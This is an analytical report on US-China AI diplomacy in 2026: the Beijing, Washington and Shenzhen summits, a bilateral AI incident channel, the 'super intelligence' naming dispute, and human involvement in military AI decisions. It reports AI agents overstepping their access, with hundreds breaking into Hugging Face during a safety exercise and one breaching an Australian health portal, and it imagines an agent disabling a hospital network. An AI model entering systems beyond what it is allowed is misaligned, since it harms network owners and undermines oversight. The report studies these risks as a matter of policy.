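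Neither government repeated or disowned the Lima statement's sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. Washington did restate its own human-in-the-loop policy that month, but such a policy need not be a commitment to any other country. Some Chinese scholars still supported the sentence. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whose views AI Safety in China collected, proposed extending it to Britain, France and Russia and writing detailed rules for applying it. He thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command was unrealistic, so the two countries would need to agree on which uses to prohibit.

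### What Beijing settled on AI

Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reported that a US official told reporters before the summit that the American side wanted to use the leaders' meeting to start talking about AI and find out whether the two governments needed a regular channel for it. The journalist Laurie Chen, citing a source briefed on the contacts, wrote that China had already suggested a formal dialogue led by Bessent and a Chinese vice finance minister, Liao Min. She noted that expectations were low, partly because neither finance ministry specialises in AI.

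Bessent was the first to describe the outcome, telling CNBC on 14 May that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful AI models away from hostile non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists (Lawder, in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). He said Beijing was willing to talk because the United States was ahead. He later ranked the AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements.

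Trump was vaguer, telling reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", which he described as "the standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". When a reporter asked whether that included biological, nuclear and cyber risks, he replied, "Could be, yeah." His account calls for some caution, because a moment earlier he had said first that advanced chips did not come up in the talks, then that they did. A week later, he said he had discussed AI safeguards with Xi, but spoke mostly about Xi's acknowledgement of how well America was doing (Guldogan, 2026, *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China’s Xi*).

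On 19 May, answering a question from a journalist at its state broadcaster, China confirmed that the presidents had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026). Guo, the ministry's spokesperson, spoke of promoting the development of AI and improving its governance. He did not mention non-state actors, a protocol or military uses.

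The two sides' statements show that the presidents agreed to hold talks but had not publicly settled their purpose. The purpose was also unsettled after Woodside, and that had worked out badly in Geneva. Bessent's narrow subject was still a better start than a general mandate, because neither government wants a criminal group to get a model that can break into power grids, and the two can discuss preventing this without revealing how their own armed forces use AI. The unofficial dialogues had also done some of the groundwork. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, they led to a Brookings report, published earlier in 2026, on a common understanding of the risks from such groups.

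The subject also matters for crisis stability, since the victim of a criminal's attack might blame a government. But it leaves out AI in nuclear command and AI-enabled weapons, the cases that had worried Washington and Beijing in 2024. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who had helped run the unofficial talks with Brookings, wrote just before the summit that one side could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. She recommended a way for the governments to tell each other about AI incidents, along with joint exercises and exchanges on how to test models. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insisted on reciprocity and warned that China would not accept being brought into risk assessments that Washington alone had defined.

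Trump's comments on hacking show how difficult such an arrangement would be. He said that he had raised Chinese cyberattacks with Xi and that Xi had brought up American ones in response. Asked about Chinese code hidden in American infrastructure for use in a conflict, he called it "very possible" and added, "we're doing things to them". If each government expects the other to be inside its networks, neither will easily believe that an intrusion was an accident.

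The Beijing summit in May produced an agreement to talk about AI, and the presidents set up an incident channel four months later at the White House. A Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) both date the alert system to the September meeting. Later reports can leave the impression that the channel was set up in Beijing. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, credits the May and September summits together with improving communication on AI risks.

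Bessent had expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, by mid-July at the latest, but they did not. On 21 July Quartz (2026), drawing on a Reuters report with five unnamed sources, wrote that he would lead an American delegation before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. The two sides had not yet settled the date, place, agenda or participants. China expected to take another month to decide which ministries to send. Its delegation had brought a political complaint to Geneva two years earlier, but this time it wanted the discussions to be technical, not political.

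## The Washington agreement of September 2026: a dialogue and an incident channel

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold an AI dialogue and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Their published texts match closely except in what they call the technology, and give almost no detail about how the channel will work.

### Why AI returned to the agenda

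In mid-2026 AI agents from American laboratories entered outside computer systems without authorisation. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. It also reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack, but Beijing might have seen the same intrusion as one.

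Leaders of American technology companies publicly called for slower AI development. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed these appeals as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Trump also resisted them, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up, and rejected demands for new rules, Deutschlandfunk's *USA und China sprechen über Informationsaustausch bei KI-Entwicklung* (2026) reported. Before the summit, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same way (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*).

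That left the two governments few options. An incident channel was one of them, because it does not limit what either country may build.

The competition had also become closer. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 9% on benchmark scores in May and about 3% by early October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). American officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output, and Beijing denied it. This made cooperation harder but gave Washington more reason to want warnings from Beijing, since Chinese agents could now go wrong in much the same way.

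### The New York talks, 20 September

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on Sunday 20 September, four days before Trump received Xi. It was their first in-person meeting since just before the Beijing summit. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, and Li Chenggang, China's top trade negotiator, joined them.

Afterwards, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*). He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". He also said the two countries had agreed to set up a dialogue on common goals and threats. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent has since said the dialogue could cover the spread of cyber and biological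 weapons capabilities to non-state actors, which he had already raised in May, and autonomous agents that nobody can control.

Greer said American export controls were not on the agenda for the AI talks. Leaving them out avoided a repeat of the 2024 argument in Geneva, although He's team could still raise them as a trade issue.

The Chinese account was much shorter. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in the general terms of its title and does not refer to an alert system. As of Sunday evening, China had not publicly endorsed the American proposal for one. By the following Saturday, both governments had announced a channel. Its limited content may explain why they agreed so quickly.

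### Two accounts of the summit

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September and met Trump at the White House on the 24th. The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), at about 11:30 p.m. on the 25th. China published a list of eight results the next day. The table compares the American wording, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the wording in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

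| | American fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
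| What to call the technology | the two countries agreed to use "super intelligence" | not mentioned |

In their formal accounts in September, both governments described the dialogue's purpose with the same phrase, "risks and benefits", which puts risks first. This was a change from earlier meetings. After Woodside, only the White House mentioned risk, and in May 2026 the Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of development and governance (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

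The word "benefits" could still revive the old dispute, because Beijing can argue that it covers access to American chips and models. Xi came close to that argument at the White House. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account in Hindustan Times' *Trump hails Xi meet as ‘very productive’*, he said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other".

In the same remarks, Xi said that AI "must be kept under human control". He was speaking about AI in general and did not say which decisions humans must make. Neither government's passage on AI repeats the Lima sentence on the decision to use nuclear weapons or mentions military uses of AI.

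The word "next" implies that the New York talks, or some earlier contact, counted as the first exchange, but Yeni Şafak, citing the US administration, describes the November talks as inaugural. If New York was the first session, the dialogue began with a meeting of finance and trade officials who spent much of their time on tariffs.

Another addition to the texts, the word "respect", could affect how long the talks last. In May the White House had described a relationship of strategic stability based on "fairness and reciprocity", and in September both governments put "respect" before those words. Wang Yi later said that respect includes respecting the other side's core interests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a supplement of Chinese state-media content. The White House has not adopted his definition. But if Washington approves another arms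 package for Taiwan, Beijing could call the approval a breach of the agreed wording and suspend the AI dialogue in protest, as it suspended the nuclear consultations in 2024.

### The dispute over "super intelligence"

On 22 September Trump announced that his administration would call AI "super intelligence", or SI, in official communications (The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*). He thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The change was new even to his own negotiators, since two days earlier Bessent had said the talks would be called the "US-China AI dialogue".

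After meeting Xi, Trump posted that the Chinese president "seemed to like" the new name. The fact sheet presented this impression as an agreement between the two countries, and some journalists repeated it as fact. For example, Stan (2026) wrote in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Trump and Xi had "agreed to call AI super intelligence".

Beijing did not say that. About eight hours after the fact sheet appeared, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson answered a question about the term (*外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*, 2026). In the official English version, published as Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), China "attaches importance" to the American position and "respects their choice of the term". The spokesperson added that AI was still developing and that the parties could keep talking "to seek consensus",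 which suggests they had not yet reached one.

A Reuters report in NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue* made the answer sound warmer by saying that Beijing "valued" Washington's use of the term. The Chinese verb, *zhongshi*, can mean "value", but in the original its object is the American position, not the new name. China's list of results uses "AI" throughout, and on 28 September Guo called the talks an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". Beijing has neither confirmed nor denied that Xi liked the term. The record shows at most that China will not object when Americans use the term.

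The dispute probably matters little as long as American officials treat the two terms as synonyms. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that would outperform people at nearly everything. An official under pressure could argue that an ordinary agent's break-in to a network was not an "SI incident" and so did not require a message. The scholars in the unofficial dialogue had spent years on a glossary to prevent such misunderstandings.

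### What an incident channel needs

Before the two governments can tell each other about an incident, they have to learn of it themselves. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. This is awkward for Trump because it would mean a new rule. He could rely on voluntary reports, but a company whose agent has damaged a foreign network has good reason to consult its lawyers before telling the government. Beijing could probably compel its companies to report more easily, but it may have trouble alerting Washington, since Chinese officials below the top have rarely had the authority to talk to American officials in a crisis.

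The two governments also need a threshold for sending a message. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's network and forcing the hospital to close.

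Triolo's threshold would alert a government to problems early, but it might produce so many notices that staff stopped reading them closely. Chan's would produce fewer notices but miss some of the incidents that matter most for crisis stability. For example, an agent that moves through a missile-warning network and breaks nothing does no physical or economic harm, yet it could frighten a government far more than a hospital outage. The two sides could set a low threshold for a short list of sensitive systems and a higher one for everything else, though the list would also show a rival where to look.

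Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, divides incidents by cause into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. A government reporting an accident has to admit that something built in its own country went wrong, whereas one reporting an attack by criminals may want to warn the other side or ask for help. Her distinction is harder to apply in the first hours, when the victim may know only that its computers have failed.

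Each side then needs a named office with people who can understand a technical report. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff at the existing AI safety institutions or at new regulators. The office has to be staffed at all hours. China's Foreign Ministry was not when the American ambassador sought a meeting after the 2001 collision.

A standard message would save time in an emergency. It could state what happened and when, which systems the agent reached, whether it is still running, and whom to contact. At a Brookings discussion in October, Chan proposed "selective sharing", in which the governments start with limited information, including incidents that are already public, and add to it over time, rather than first negotiating exactly what each side must disclose. The Hugging Face break-in would be a good practice case, because both sides could discuss it without revealing much secret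 information.

During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow signed formal agreements that set out their duties to notify each other. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, doubts that arms control is the right framework for AI at this stage. He says the United States and China see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He thinks standards, principles and guidelines are more realistic. A message format could begin as a guideline, although a government could ignore a guideline more easily than a formal agreement.

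Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A useful notice might expose a weakness in a company's model, and the reply might reveal how the victim detected the intruder. Each government will suspect the other of using the channel to gather intelligence, especially while they are arguing about the copying of American models. They could limit early messages to what the recipient needs to stop the damage, such as the network addresses the agent is using.

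Finally, Sisson says that communication should quickly reach both presidents if an incident affects nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure. Only this leader-level part of the channel would resemble the Cold War "red telephone" to which some have compared it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Most messages would pass between technical offices without reaching either president.

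In their September texts, the governments said only that there would be a bilateral channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. As of early December, the texts still contained no reporting requirement, threshold, office, message format, rule on secrecy or route to the leaders.

### A hospital goes offline

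Suppose that an American company's AI agent, working on a long task, disables the network of a hospital in a Chinese city. The table shows the steps from detecting the incident to replying to the message about it. The times are illustrative and assume that every element of the channel exists.

| Hours after the outage | What should happen | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Hospital technicians alert Chinese authorities, who trace the traffic to American servers | Investigators take it for an American government operation |
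| 2 | The company notices, stops the agent and reports to the American office | The company waits for legal advice, or has no way to see what the agent is doing |
| 3 | The American office decides that the incident meets the threshold and drafts a notice | Officials disagree about the threshold, or security agencies object to the details |
| 4 | The notice reaches the Chinese office | Nobody is on duty, or nobody there can interpret it |
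| 4.5 | The Chinese office acknowledges the notice and passes it to investigators and, if necessary, to the leadership | The duty officer lacks the authority to acknowledge it |
| 8 | China replies with its own findings, and the American office confirms that the agent has stopped | Beijing has already accused Washington in public, or withholds a reply in protest |

The second step may be the weakest. If the agent runs on a model that anyone can download, the developer may have no record of what it did or who was using it. The American office would then learn about the incident from China or the news. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the approach to open-source models among the questions the two governments need to settle, along with who attends the talks and how the dialogue relates to chip export controls.

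The channel should therefore carry questions as well as notices. Chinese officials might detect the intrusion first and ask whether the agent is American. The American office might honestly answer no and discover an hour later that it was wrong, which would damage its credibility in the next incident. A good format would let the office answer that it does not know yet.

Even a prompt notice is only partial evidence of an accident, because a government that had ordered the attack could send one too. Suppose that Chinese officials initially see a 20% chance that the attack was deliberate. They expect the American office to send a notice within four hours in 60% of genuine accidents, and they think an attacker would send a false one 15% of the time. If a notice arrives, Bayes' rule gives the chance of a deliberate attack as

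0.2 × 0.15 / (0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 6%.

If no notice arrives, the chance rises to about 35%. Before the channel existed, silence would have left Chinese officials' estimate at 20%. Silence raises the estimate more as the channel becomes more reliable. If they expected a notice in 90% of accidents, silence would raise their estimate to 68%.

A channel that usually works can therefore make an incident more dangerous when it fails. This favours modest promises at first, since a government that has promised to report everything will cause more alarm when a company misses something. It also favours sending a short first message before anyone knows the full story. The message would be more convincing if it included information that an attacker would be reluctant to give away, such as how to block the agent.

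During a confrontation over Taiwan, Chinese officials might begin with an estimate much higher than 20%, and the same notice would reassure them less.

### What economic officials could not settle

Bessent and He were a practical choice because they had managed the trade war together and had access to their presidents. Both also had an interest in protecting banks, companies and power grids from stray AI agents or criminals. Chan told the Brookings audience that official talks matter partly because they show that the Chinese leadership has approved the subject. A vice premier's involvement provided some of that approval.

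But neither man commands forces or runs a missile-warning system. They could agree that a hospital outage warrants a message to the other side, but they could not explain how their armed forces use AI or promise that neither side would interfere with the other's nuclear communications. Bessent said the mechanism was for national security incidents, which could include an intrusion into a military network, but the defence ministries would have to handle much of the response.

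China assigns military matters to other officials. Wang said the leaders had agreed that diplomatic channels should coordinate, that the militaries should keep up a regular dialogue, and that departments such as trade and finance should strengthen their contacts. The Chinese list puts the military results after its eight numbered items, where the two armed forces agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News reported that both governments had announced faster work on military crisis communications.

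An incident involving an AI agent in a missile-warning network could fall under both arrangements or neither. The civilian office might hear about it first from a company, while the military office would be better able to judge how the other side might react. Unless the two offices share information quickly, the civilian office could be explaining an accident while the military office prepares for an attack.

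A further risk is that the economic officials also negotiate tariffs, and a quarrel over those could delay the AI talks, as arms sales had delayed the nuclear ones. In September they extended the trade truce, which was due to expire on 10 November, by two months, so they would be bargaining over tariffs again by January 2027. But both governments also need these officials to keep meeting, which may protect the AI dialogue better than a separate forum that either side could cancel without losing anything else.

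## The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026: human involvement in military decisions

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that they had agreed AI should not act alone in major military operations. If so, the two countries have extended the idea behind the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to war in general. But Bessent's interview is the only known source for the agreement. Chinese state media reported only a general remark by Xi about human control of AI, and the White House does not appear to have published an account of the meeting.

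### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Nine days before the meeting, Bessent told a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York that it would advance the new AI dialogue. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. He expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", but he did not tie human judgment to military decisions.

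Governments can compare testing methods without handing over a model or revealing how it performed. A developer might test whether a model can break into a protected network, or whether an agent stays inside the systems it is allowed to use. The second kind of test matters more for crisis stability, because a victim might mistake a straying agent for an attack. Both sides will limit what they share, however, because a good test of hacking skill can also help a developer improve that skill, and a government's choice of tests shows a rival which dangers it takes seriously. The two sides would probably start with methods that companies have already published.

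Bessent also mentioned the incident channel from the September agreement but did not claim that it was working. In 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), Hong Kong's Phoenix Television described the channel as something Bessent hoped to build with China. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture at the same dinner.

### An hour in Shenzhen

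The presidents met for about an hour during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, which China was hosting. Trump raised farm sales, Iran and oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz in his opening remarks, according to Ng, and the two also discussed Taiwan and the drug trade. That left little time to define a military promise, especially through interpreters.

According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the "security risks" of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". In the same account, Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Xinhua kept each president's own term for the technology, which is consistent with Beijing's position in September that it respected the American choice of term without adopting it.

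Xi's remark could cover military AI, but Xinhua did not mention military decisions. The Chinese newspaper Global Times (2026) translated "security risks" as "safety risks", probably because Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both. Xi had already said much the same in Washington, and The Business Times put the phrase in its headline, *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026).

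The only known White House release about AI from the trip, *ICYMI* (2026), promotes an interview that Trump gave to Fox News from Shenzhen. At a press conference in Washington on 20 November, Trump said that Xi liked the term "super intelligence", and added, "Problem is, it may be too super." He said that he and Xi had therefore agreed that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", as quoted in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

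| | Chinese account of Xi's remarks, 19 November | Bessent's interview, 20 November | Trump's press conference, 20 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | AI should always remain "under human control" | humans should "always be involved" in military decisions | no details reported |
| Military use | not mentioned | AI not to be "autonomous for major military actions" | no details reported |
| Next step | more communication and coordination | none reported | "joint guardrails" |
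| Form | state news agency report | television interview | spoken remarks |

The guardrails Trump described in November were only partly new, although KJZZ, an Arizona radio station carrying an NPR report, called them "a new move" from him. In May he had already spoken of "possibly working together for guardrails", and in September he had said he wanted to leave AI where it was. His November position was firmer than either, but he was still describing something the two governments had yet to do.

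### What Bessent said, and how far to trust it

Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, includes all three statements. Read literally, the first covers every military decision that an AI system makes, but the last covers only the launch of a major operation.

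Other outlets repeated the claim, sometimes more confidently than the evidence allows, but none of the articles cited here adds a second witness. *Trump and Xi agree to restrict AI use in military operations* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, relies on the same interview. The headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), published eight days later, includes the caveat that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

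There are reasons to believe Bessent. He had gone to Shenzhen with Trump, leads the AI talks on the American side, and repeated the point in different words. He also called it one of the trip's major achievements, which would be awkward if Beijing denied it, and no Chinese denial is known. The idea would not have been hard for Xi to accept after Lima and his own public remarks about human control.

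The reasons for caution are stronger. Bessent runs the Treasury, not the armed forces. China's defence minister, Dong Jun, was visiting Italy and Britain from 15 to 21 November, according to a Defence Ministry press conference transcript (国防部, 2026), so he was not at the meeting to work out what the promise would mean for Chinese forces. No Chinese official is known to have confirmed the promise about military decisions. In September, the White House had also announced that both countries would use the term "super intelligence", though the evidence Trump gave publicly was that Xi "seemed to like" it.

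Xi may have spoken only generally about human control, with Bessent adding the military application afterwards. Or the presidents may have discussed military decisions explicitly and Beijing preferred not to publish it. The public record doesn't show which happened. Until China confirms the point, it is best treated as one American official's account of a spoken understanding.

### Compared with the Lima statement

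In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version also covers conventional operations, such as air strikes, blockades and perhaps cyberattacks. A crisis over Taiwan would probably begin with these, long before anyone considered using a nuclear weapon, so a clear promise about them could do more for crisis stability than the Lima statement did.

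His wording is much looser, however. A person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, for instance by receiving a notice that the software has chosen a target. "Major" has no agreed meaning here, and each side could decide for itself whether an operation qualified, so a commander could let software run a raid by calling it minor.

Both governments also published the Lima sentence in matching English texts, so an American diplomat can quote China's own words back to Chinese officials, but could quote only Bessent about Shenzhen.

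A nuclear strike would be a major military action, so Bessent's sentence also covers nuclear use, but it sets a lower standard than the Lima sentence does. Neither government has withdrawn the Lima statement, which remains the better text to cite on nuclear use. Both sentences leave out the warnings and advice that lead to a decision.

### A drone swarm, a missile defence and a cyber operation

Three invented cases show how much depends on the wording. In the first, a commander sends 200 drones to destroy the air-defence radars in an area 30 kilometres across. Software finds the radars, divides them among the drones and attacks. A person launched the operation, so the attack meets Bessent's narrowest version. His broadest version would require a human to be involved in choosing each target. But if the software proposed 120 targets in ten minutes, an operator approving them all would have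 five seconds for each. That operator would be involved but could hardly judge whether each target was legitimate.

The Lima statement would not apply, because the drones carry conventional explosives. Yet one of the radars might also be used to detect nuclear missiles, and its loss could make the other side fear a nuclear attack. A rule that kept swarms away from such radars would prevent this more reliably than a rule about human involvement, though the two governments would have to tell each other which radars to avoid.

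Missile defence raises the opposite problem, because waiting for a human can be fatal. If a warship detects a missile 25 kilometres away, flying at one kilometre a second, the crew has 25 seconds to respond. Navies already have defences that can fire automatically once an officer has switched them to automatic mode. Bessent's broadest version would allow this only if switching on that mode counts as involvement in every shot that follows. Officials in both countries would probably say that it does, because otherwise their ships would be exposed.

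Shooting down one missile would not normally be a "major" action, but if the target turned out to be a crewed aircraft near Taiwan, the same kind of automated decision could start a war. Nobody can tell when the system fires whether the action will prove major, so the rule would need to depend on something the crew can know in advance. For example, the two navies could allow automatic fire only at objects flying too fast to be crewed aircraft.

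Cyber operations are the hardest case. Officers might approve an operation to enter a rival's military supply network and let an AI agent choose its own route over several days. The agent could reach a server that also carries nuclear communications. The planners would see no broken promise, because they regard the operation as quiet spying and a human approved it, but the victim might see preparation for a first strike. If an intelligence agency ran the operation, its lawyers could argue that it was not a military action.

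Company AI agents that stray into foreign networks fall further outside the promise, because no military decision is involved. Only the incident channel could help in those cases. Bessent's wording most clearly forbids an AI system that starts a large attack by itself, which neither government is known to want.

### Chips and "globalist regulation"

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department issued rules that make it harder for Chinese companies to use some advanced chips and servers remotely. American export controls had already limited which chips China could buy, but a Chinese company could still rent time on better chips in a data centre abroad. The new rules apply to such data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times.

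In November 2026 China protested against the new chip rules but did not cancel the meeting, and talks continued, at least at the top level. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which Ng says he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Two years earlier, by contrast, China had responded to arms sales to Taiwan by suspending its nuclear talks with the United States.

The rules still complicate the AI dialogue. When he announced the military understanding in an interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He insisted that human involvement in military operations had nothing to do with competition. KJZZ describes him as more hawkish on China than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has favoured selling American chips to the country. Chinese officials therefore have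 to discuss AI risk with someone who also wants to limit their companies' computing power. Cui Fan, a Beijing economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

Trump said something close to this openly. At his press conference he said that only "older chips" should go to China. He said he could accept selling none, though he acknowledged that China would then make its own. He also said, "Whoever wins SI wins."

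Trump rejected wider AI rules on the day he met Xi. He told the APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said that the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation" (*‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). This is consistent with his announcement of joint guardrails, because an understanding between two presidents needs no international body and Trump can abandon it at any time.

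A private arrangement between the two strongest AI powers suits Beijing less well, because it would be hard to reconcile with China's position that the United Nations should lead on AI rules. China has argued for this since before the Geneva talks and has courted developing countries on that basis. This conflict may be one reason the Chinese account stayed general, though no Chinese official has said so.

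### The three-way declaration on nuclear weapons

On the afternoon of 19 November, Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. They issued a short "Declaration toward Peace" with four numbered points, the last on nuclear weapons. In it they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed in 1985. They also promised a dialogue on "reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The declaration, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces, does not mention AI or human control.

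The promise of a dialogue is the more useful part. China had not returned to its nuclear consultations with the United States since suspending them in 2024, and it has now told both the United States and Russia that it will discuss nuclear risks. Xi also urged the three countries to keep communication channels open and set up ways to prevent and manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. He warned that mistrust could turn minor friction into a major conflict. This is close to the American argument for crisis lines, which Chinese strategists have long resisted, and his warning would carry more weight if China began answering the lines it already has.

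The leaders gave no date for the dialogue and did not agree to negotiate nuclear cuts, which Trump has wanted since his first term. Before the talks, Trump said the three countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons and the risk of their use, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China still has little reason to accept limits while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the other two countries. Global Times called three-way negotiations at this stage neither fair nor realistic.

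Putin said afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, called the sentence on nuclear war "positive" but wanted "much more than rhetoric".

A dialogue on nuclear risks would be a natural place to discuss AI in missile warning and command, with officials who know those systems. Washington and Beijing could also use it to ask Russia to join the Lima commitment. But three-way talks allow more disputes than two-way talks, and one over Ukraine could stop discussions that Washington and Beijing both wanted.

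### The dialogue and the incident channel in early December

The two governments had promised to hold another exchange in the AI dialogue by the end of November, but by early December neither was known to have announced a separate session. They may have held one in private, or they may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, in which case they met the deadline without the technical discussion that Bessent had described on 10 November.

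The two governments' handling of trade makes a secret session on AI less likely. On 19 November China's Commerce Ministry announced that the new Board of Trade, which the two governments had set up to negotiate tariff cuts, had met by video on 13 November. They could easily have announced a first meeting of AI specialists in the same way, and both presidents could have presented it as progress.

There is no public evidence that the incident channel is working either. Neither government is known to have named an office to run it, sent a test message or reported an incident through it. Trump had a practical reason to want it running, because a growing number of technology outages in the United States had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. The channel could exist without publicity, and the two governments might not disclose a real message. But AI companies and network operators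 would need to know which office to call, and if they had never heard of the channel, many of the incidents it was meant for would not be reported through it.

In Shenzhen the two sides agreed to draw up an "action plan" for their relationship, according to Xinhua. The plan could set a date for the dialogue, assign an office to run the channel, or include Bessent's point about military decisions in a text that both governments publish. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to deal with unfinished tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

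## What survived each change of administration, and why

The White House has changed hands five times since the direct line between the two presidents opened in 1998, but only the 2025 change came after the two governments had begun talking about AI. The leaders' calls and the officers' meetings on safety at sea continued after it, but the talks on AI and on nuclear weapons did not resume.

Those talks had already stopped before the change of president, which mainly removed the American officials who might have revived them.

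| Case | Level | What the two sides agreed | Same words published? | What followed within a year | What interrupted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hainan collision, April 2001 | Ambassador and ministers | Letter that freed the American crew | One negotiated letter | Crew went home; no new crisis line | Slow decisions in Beijing |
| Milley's calls, October 2020 and January 2021 | Senior generals | Nothing; Milley said no attack was coming | No; nearly all accounts are American | No call between defence chiefs | New administration in Washington |
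| Military talks, August 2022 | Defence officials and commanders | Nothing; China cancelled three sets of talks | No | One conversation between ministers | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, then the balloon |
| Nuclear consultations, November 2023 | Senior officials | Nothing; the presidents then endorsed more talks | No | China declined a second meeting | Taiwan arms sales, by China's account |
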